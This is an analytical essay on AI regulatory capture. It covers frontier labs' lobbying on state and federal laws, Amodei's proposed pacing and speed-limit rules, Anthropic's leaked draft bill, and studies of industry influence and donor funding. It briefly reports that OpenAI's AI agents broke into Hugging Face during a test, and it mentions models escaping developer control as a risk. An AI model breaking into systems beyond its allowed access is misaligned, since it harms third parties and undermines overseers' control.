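The companies gave up little by supporting these laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the state bills and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, has since told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and that the company wants states to pass tougher rules. He dismissed the worry about small firms by pointing to the $500 million revenue threshold: "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold."

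### Who should make the rules

The companies have disagreed more sharply over whether states should make these laws at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Two months later House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into President Trump's budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed senators to keep it.

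Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium. This angered White House staff at a time when most technology executives were courting them, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times for federal transparency rules instead of a moratorium (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

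OpenAI's request and the lobbying for the moratorium are strong evidence of corrosive capture. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Its supporters argued that because a company trains a model once and then sells it everywhere, the strictest large state ends up regulating the whole country. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, warned that if Congress did nothing, California would govern 300 million Americans who had not consented to its laws.

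The burden of conflicting state laws is easy to exaggerate, at least for the largest companies. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a conservative blog post by lockestep1776 in favor of a national standard, points out that a company covered by both laws will meet the shorter deadline.

House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill at the end of 2025, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. Trump then ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. That effort stalled in the courts, and by June 2026 Congress was discussing a deal in which companies would accept federal duties and states would give up some powers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle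 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the Obernolte–Trahan draft, under which large developers would hire licensed auditors every six months and could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal plans that month. OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Trump had just signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers (Faegre Drinker, 2026), but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,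 wanted mandatory tests (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, 2026, and backed AI bills in California, where it had opposed SB 1047 two years before. Eighteen months earlier, it had been offering voluntary cooperation. One possible reason for the change is that in July, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A more self-interested possible reason is that more states had passed laws, and a company facing many state laws may prefer a single federal one, even if it is strict. Both pressures had built up by September, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which one led OpenAI to change its position.

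### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and asked the companies to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because he thought a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to check that they had, but he did not call for an end to training.

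Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit a team of embedded outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

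Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, the expense could still create a barrier. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 40 percent of the revenue of a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. A smaller lab would need fewer evaluators and would pay less, but someone in the industry could fairly ask Amodei how much less. The companies have also found the commitment awkward. thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they were letting evaluators in without an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

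The second step raises the same Sherman Act problem as Sacks's advice that the companies slow down together. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on how to reduce the antitrust risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

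Letting competitors coordinate would weaken antitrust law, which protects customers, so critics have good reason to be suspicious of the idea. But Anthropic raised the issue before it became a market leader. In 2023, when it was far behind OpenAI, it asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed.

Companies might want a binding agreement because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma. As an invented example, suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. If a law made both slow down, each would get 3.

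Two companies that want to fix prices face the same prisoner's dilemma as AI labs that want to slow down. Each company earns more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. So although the dilemma explains why labs would ask for a binding rule, it doesn't rule out that they are acting as a cartel. The two cases differ in their effect on everyone else, since high prices hurt customers and a slowdown might prevent a disaster.

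Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic could read this as an admission that the plan would protect Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should police itself. Amodei partly agreed. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he called regulation of every American frontier company the most effective method. He also recommended voluntary agreements because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

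### Anthropic's private draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given members of Congress a draft federal bill. The bill would require developers of frontier models to test them, publish the findings and have independent evaluators review them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, to stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business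 Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Many of the angriest critics were people who want strict AI safety laws. thezvi collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would make it even harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model. It directed judges to weigh the harm to the developer, and it seemed to stop states from suspending models at all. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft didn't meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law. In June the company had written that Congress should not do so without a federal regime at least as strong as the one in its framework, and the draft was weaker. Mother Jones made a different complaint in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has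 an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), that the bill ignored harms such as fraud.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other labs had. But he found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gave officials much more power to write detailed rules. He also noted that the government would not license the evaluators. Labs could choose and pay them, so evaluators might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome review.

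Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that preemption should be "scalpel-like", that the draft left state liability law alone, and that Anthropic would rewrite the clause to make the states' role clearer. Anthropic had also added provisions since the summer, including one that would let courts halt a model that a company used only internally.

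Cimino's defense of the 50-death threshold was less convincing. He said that it came directly from California law. SB 53 does use those numbers, but it uses them to set a modest duty for developers, who must plan for and disclose risks of that size. Anthropic's draft used them to set a high barrier for the government, which could not stop anything unless the danger met the threshold and was also imminent.

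Anthropic had reason to fear an unrestrained government. CNA reported that the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. Bullock thought that a person who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. The risk of abuse explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why states should lose their powers too. On that point, the draft looks like an attempt to weaken laws that Anthropic had supported in public. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

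Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objected instead to the size threshold. It pointed out that the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York and about a hundredth of what the latest models use. On its own, a threshold that low could catch small competitors, but the framework behind the bill, Anthropic (2026), covers a developer only if it also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. A startup with $50 million in revenue and ordinary research costs would be exempt no matter how large its model.

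Safety is also a reason to lower the figure. Amodei (2023) told the Senate that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about an eighth as many in 2026, which is close to Anthropic's number. The test for research spending is more ambiguous, since it would cover a well-funded startup with no sales. Such a startup could be dangerous, but it could also be the rival that Anthropic most fears.

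### Five principles and a speed limit

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He reversed the draft's emphasis on preemption, writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of tort liability, which lets people sue a company whose carelessness harms them. Under his proposal, a company could not defend itself against such a suit by showing that it had complied with the new law.

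The first three principles extend what Anthropic already does. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators. These rules would burden Anthropic least where it already complies, but licensing testers answers one of Bullock's objections to the draft, and a power to block internal use could hurt any lab that relies on its own models. Companies might not obey the spirit of the rules, however; thezvi noted that Anthropic had written one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own purposes.

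The fourth principle is a speed limit. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wanted to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

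This rule would burden the company asking for it more than any of the others. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic would have to program without its newest model for two or three months. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would lose nothing. Anthropic has begun to observe its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. Critics can ask why it wants the law to make everyone wait at least four times as long. One possible answer is in the prisoner's dilemma, since a long wait hurts a lab much less when its rivals have to wait too.

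Anthropic had also put off training its next model from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. Hot Air quoted an X user who suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Anthropic's competitors did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November.

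Under the fifth principle, an agency, probably the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability levels and the safeguards required at each one. It would block models that lacked the safeguards for their level. Unlike the September plan, this would not require rival companies to agree on a pace, because the agency would set it, which removes most of the antitrust problem. But the agency would have great power over the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected that Amodei had spent pages on how to control AI and none on how to control the officials. He expected that regulating labs with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and keep out new competitors.

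The law would bind only American companies. Hot Air reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best model on one index, and that Chinese models could be up to 30 times cheaper. A cartel that left out such competitors would not keep prices high for long. Hot Air concluded that the next step must be to keep foreign models out of the American market. Amodei had not proposed that, but he supported three bills meant to tighten controls on advanced chips.

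### How the requests fit capture theory

Chip controls are Anthropic's clearest request for a rule that would burden its rivals at little direct cost to itself. They would make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models. Amodei's best reply is that the controls give democracies more leverage in negotiations over safety. He also says that they have caused trouble with companies Anthropic depends on, and that Anthropic has given up sales by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled firms. If Anthropic wanted only protection from competitors, it could have let others ask for the controls.

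If the entry-barrier theory is right, closed-model companies should also seek broad restrictions on open weights. No company made such restrictions the main point of any proposal described here, and The American Conservative concedes that Amodei did not mention open models in his September essay. But the fifth principle could still restrict open weights indirectly. An agency could require safeguards that a developer cannot maintain after publishing the weights, which would make sufficiently capable open models illegal in practice.

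Corrosive capture explains more of what the companies have done. OpenAI's work in Brussels, the opposition to SB 1047, the lobbying for the moratorium, and the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft would all have avoided or weakened rules. The companies' best defense is that some of those rules were badly designed, and that one good federal law would protect people better than many state laws. Anthropic's campaign against the moratorium and its defense of tort liability are hard to explain as corrosive capture, because both exposed the company to more law than it would otherwise have faced.

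The requests varied by company and year. Apart from the license, OpenAI mostly asked for lighter rules up to 2025. Anthropic asked for heavier ones, with the October draft as the main exception.

### What the public record leaves out

Two of the most revealing documents were private until the press obtained them. Time obtained the paper OpenAI had given the EU, and someone gave Politico the draft containing Anthropic's preemption clause. In both cases the company privately asked for weaker regulation than it supported in public. Two documents are a small sample, and reporters are more likely to publish ones that embarrass someone, but they are a reason to doubt that public endorsements fully reflect what companies ask for in private. Private conversations could also count in a company's favor. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53, which would be good evidence of sincerity if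 Wiener's staff or the other parties confirmed it.

Companies can also stay silent while trade associations object to a bill, or endorse it once they know it will pass. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the RAISE Act only after Hochul had negotiated its final terms, so their praise is weak evidence of what they wanted during the negotiations.

A company also risks little by asking for a strict law that has no chance of passing. Trump had rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay, so Amodei faced little risk of regulation when he proposed one. The November elections then gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favors strong AI laws, said an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, but overriding a Trump veto would take 67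 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would be short by 11 votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin saw a better chance in must-pass legislation, which is harder for a president to veto. If one of those bills includes a version of the speed limit, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to fight for it.

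## Interviews and document counts on industry influence

Leaked drafts and testimony show what particular companies wanted from particular laws. Some researchers have tried to describe the AI industry's influence more generally, by interviewing people who work on AI policy or by counting what appears in news articles, hearings and letters to regulators. None of them set out to test whether warnings of extinction serve corporate interests, but their results are relevant because they give some idea of whether companies mostly try to strengthen rules or weaken them.

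### What policy experts worried about

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and most of the others were academics or people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with experts in Europe. All interviewees were anonymous.

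Wei and his co-authors define capture more strictly than most accusers do. Industry must have influenced a policy, and the policy must harm the public interest. Failed lobbying is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good law. The definition covers both corrosive and entry-barrier capture.

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Some also feared that regulation would serve some goals too much and neglect others. That fear resembles the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But the experts named 14 goals for regulation and disagreed about which ones mattered, so they presumably also disagreed about what a law might neglect.

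Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not built successful businesses from their products. That was in early 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have much more to protect. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A compliance bill of $10 million would add only 1 percent to the cost of such a run. The argument is weaker for a company that builds on someone else's open model, because it doesn't pay for a training run of that size.

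The former congressional staffer thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does. Such a law could combine both kinds of capture, since it could be too weak to protect the public and still be expensive for a startup.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, meaning that companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policy, and nine mentioned companies withholding information or releasing it selectively. These counts may be inflated, because the interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, and people recognize more items on a list than they would think of unprompted.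 This is less of a problem for the worry about weak regulation, because the interviewer asked what companies wanted from policy before showing the table.

Lobbying records show that companies are very active but don't show what they want. Industry organizations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count by Luyi Cheng and Mike Tanglis that Wei and colleagues cite. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. There was little regulation to capture, since no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

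### The arguments companies use

A warning about extinction would count as agenda-setting if a company used it to steer lawmakers, but the experts mostly described companies arguing against regulation or playing down the risks. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or that safety came at the expense of innovation. To avoid regulation, some industry figures offered reassurance, claiming that the people who build AI are "not worried" about its risks because they understand how it works.

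Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar pattern in the news. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and developed a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to "playing victim". Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked any mechanisms they saw and any argument that served to justify capture. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms.

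The team found justifying arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape, in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness came next, followed by the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent. The rarer arguments were that regulation should wait until the technology matures, that it limits freedom, that lawmakers don't understand AI, that society needs AI too much to let the law hinder it, that AI can make government more efficient, and that the industry can regulate itself.

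Extinction risk is not among the 11, and nearly all of them are arguments for lighter regulation. If companies relied heavily on extinction warnings to capture regulators, the warnings should have appeared there. Twenty-six of the articles came from the months around the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the first global AI summit.

The absence would be stronger evidence if the team had searched for such warnings. To collect 75 of the articles, it searched Google News for AI policy and kept only Reuters stories whose headlines contained at least one word from a list, which included "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "summit", but not "safety", "risk", "extinction" or "Anthropic". The filter would have excluded a story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn". The search also covered only three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, so it missed Altman's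 request for licensing in May 2023, the best example of companies seeking barriers to entry, and the campaign for a moratorium on state laws in mid-2025, one of the best examples of companies seeking weaker rules.

None of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about a company supporting a rule because it would burden rivals. An annotator could record such a case as lobbying, but the count would not show whether the company wanted more regulation or less. Warnings about superhuman AI might also be recorded only as "hyping technologies", which covers speculative claims about what AI can do.

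### How firm the count is

The team drew the other 25 articles at random from 100 that its members had collected. These articles produced very different results from the Reuters stories.

| Share of articles containing | Researchers' own collection (25 articles) | Reuters search (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying** | 40% | 3% |
| **Officials moving to or from industry** | 24% | 5% |
| **Any argument justifying capture** | 52% | 48% |
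| **"Regulation stifles innovation"** | 24% | 13% |
| **Red tape** | 28% | 11% |
| **Competitiveness** | 24% | 8% |
| **Inconsistent rules** | 12% | 5% |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles but in about two of the 75 from Reuters. People who study corporate influence probably save articles about lobbying, and a wire service may rarely report on it, so neither figure is a good estimate of how common lobbying is. The combined percentages also depend on how many articles the team took from each source.

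The annotators also often disagreed. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They settled these differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. In one case, an annotator had labeled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of a government. The team then decided that only explicit threats should count and removed the label. Such discussion corrects mistakes, but another team using the same list could easily have reached a total noticeably different from 249.

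Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. They found at least one mechanism in 89 of the 100 articles, which suggests their categories were very broad. Apart from arguments and publicity, the most frequent category was breaking or evading existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that ignores copyright law may do a lot of harm, but it hasn't captured a regulator in Wei's sense unless it also changes how officials write or enforce the law. In a summary for general readers, they nevertheless write that the industry's control of regulation "poses significant threat to rule of law". They may be right, but to show it they would need evidence about what happened to the laws.

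### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect anyone to pause development.

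Leach treats these shared beliefs as a sign of industry influence, but the hearings do not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker did not get the metaphor from that testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

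The witnesses were also less uniform than Leach suggests. Leach describes them as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives. The paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, only eight of whom have "tech industry" as their sole label. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academics and industry, brings the total to ten. Bengio had signed the same letter as Russell.

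Altman proposed licensing at the first hearing. Leach quotes him on climate change and on protecting small companies, but does not discuss the licenses, and writes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would limit the power of AI companies. An agency that could revoke a company's license would have had considerable power over it, whatever Altman's reasons for suggesting one. The omission matters because the licensing proposal is the first place to look for evidence on whether companies seek barriers to entry.

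### What companies write to regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. A company with many experts could use this procedure to overwhelm an agency with technical material, a strategy the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared businesses with other kinds of commenter.

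In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information.

However, citations are a poor measure of the advantage that worries critics. OpenAI can tell an agency how its models behave without citing anyone, and the agency may have no way to check. Companies may also leave formal arguments to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Some of Wei's interviewees said these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

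About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other organizations cited their own about as often, so the comments do not support the view that companies are uniquely self-serving in their use of evidence. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society organizations and ten were businesses. However, 64 percent of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

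Tran and colleagues go too far when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of sources. An honest broker, in this sense, widens the choices available to policymakers, but a group could cite court cases, journal articles and government reports that all favor the same policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies the commenters supported and could not tell whether any comment changed a rule. Many comments probably don't change rules. In a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where the agencies cited a comment.

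### Safety as an argument for lighter rules

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can also use the language of safety to avoid regulation. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, companies' technical claims about safety can lead regulators to rely on voluntary standards, which suit the industry better. A company might, for example, publish tests of its own models and then tell lawmakers that the tests make a law unnecessary.

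Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had a similar concern. They cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises to apply as its models improve, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They thought such promises set the agenda for later regulation and were partly meant to convince policymakers that companies were being careful. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, since a voluntary practice can be a good one. When California wrote existing industry practice into SB 53, the companies' promises may have given lawmakers a useful model or kept them from asking for more.

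Yew and Judge believe that talk of safety can produce too little regulation, which is close to the opposite of Yann LeCun's view that it produces too much. Each could be right about some companies, but a critic who makes both charges against the same company needs to say which laws it strengthened and which it weakened. The two arguments also involve different kinds of statement, since a company reassures the public when it says its model has passed a safety test and alarms the public when it warns of extinction. Evidence that companies use safety tests to resist regulation is therefore not evidence that they invented the danger.

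### Could the studies have found barriers to entry?

Most of this research points toward corrosive capture, but its methods probably make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who currently worked for a company developing general-purpose models. This excluded the large companies' staff, but also startups and open-weight developers who say that regulation would ruin them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of people in the industry who allege capture, including LeCun and Marc Andreessen. Such people do have an interest in alleging it, but they are also the most likely to know of a rule that would shut them out, which think-tank staff may overlook.

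Birhane and colleagues built their list partly from research on tobacco, oil and drug companies, and Leach set out to find industry-friendly ways of talking about technology. Researchers who start with examples of companies resisting regulation will notice more of them sooner. An equally committed critic of licensing could have started with taxi medallions and listed only mechanisms that keep out competitors.

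The studies also draw on some of the same events. Birhane and colleagues and Wei's interviewees both mention Cédric O, a former French minister who joined Mistral. According to the interviewees, he had been critical of the technology industry in government but then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The two mentions of this case count as one piece of evidence. The case also counts against the view that startups are only victims of capture, because Mistral was trying to escape the rules.

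Even a perfect count would not show which kind of capture does more damage. Executives often complain about red tape, and most of the complaints change nothing, but a single licensing law could keep competitors out for decades. One successful push for such a law might therefore matter more than a hundred attempts to weaken rules.

Still, the methods probably don't explain the whole pattern. Wei's interviewees could have said that companies wanted to keep out competitors, but few did. The companies' requests, including OpenAI's paper in Brussels and the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft bill, also tend to favor weaker rules. These requests are better evidence than the interviews or the news counts because they show what a company wanted and from whom.

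The public comments could provide a much better test. Tran and colleagues included "Open Weight Model" and "Open Model Weights" among their search terms, so their collection may well contain companies' own statements about whether the government should restrict open models. Someone could record from each comment which rule the company asked for, which developers the rule would bind, and whether it would bind the company itself. If companies that sell closed models had mostly asked for broad restrictions on open ones, LeCun would have far stronger evidence than he has now.

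## Who funds the warnings and who funds the opposition

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both fund AI safety groups and invested in Anthropic before it had a product to sell. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz among the others. It is much harder to establish whether their investments have affected their giving.

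### The donors and their shares

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through a foundation called Good Ventures. They take advice from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the organization's grants since 2014 at more than $4 billion, including $336 million, about 8 percent, for AI safety. In 2024 the organization spent roughly $50 million on AI safety, two-thirds of it on evaluations and benchmarks. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

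Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. She estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Longterm Wiki's figures imply a smaller total of about $560 million, since it estimates that Coefficient's $336 million is about 60 percent of outside funding for AI safety. The two estimates may count different things, since some people would include campaigns for a pause and others only research.

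Weiss-Blatt concludes that this is a top-down network, not a grassroots movement. Her map supports the claim that a few donors fund many groups, but groups can share a donor and a vocabulary without coordinating. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

David Sacks thinks the money has changed public opinion. He cites polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the polling is weak evidence about the effect of grants. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If donors had manufactured American distrust of AI, people would probably share the donors' fears.

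The donors' possible gains depend partly on who owns the shares. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Moskovitz said that all their Anthropic shares were in their foundation and brought them "no personal benefit". The foundation would still have more to give away if the price rose. His fortune also comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, has opposed some of the rules his grantees want.

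In September 2026, Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic stock made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion, the top of Forbes's range (Bass, 2026). Protos found $10.1 billion in assets in the foundation's latest tax filing, but the filing does not name Anthropic. If the $10.1 billion excludes the Anthropic stake, the stake would be about 43 percent of a $17.8 billion total. If it includes the stake, Bass could be right.

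Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, and *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, in Mint, cites an estimate that their shares could be worth as much as $200 billion when the company lists. Their pledges would then be worth up to $160 billion, about 40 times what Coefficient has granted across all subjects since 2014. According to thezvi, Anthropic has also contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If even a small part of this money goes to AI safety groups, those groups could depend on Anthropic's success far more than they do now.

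The donors and the company also have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined the company that January to work on safety strategy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the holding listed for her in Anthropic's prospectus includes his stock options. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

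Open Philanthropy disclosed some of these ties long before Anthropic existed. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it wrote that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic four years after that grant, so the investment cannot be why he began to fund work on AI risk, though it could affect what he funds today. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its grant investigators are often "closely tied" to the people they fund. It requires them to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might create a conflict, but disclosure helps only if someone else then makes the decision.

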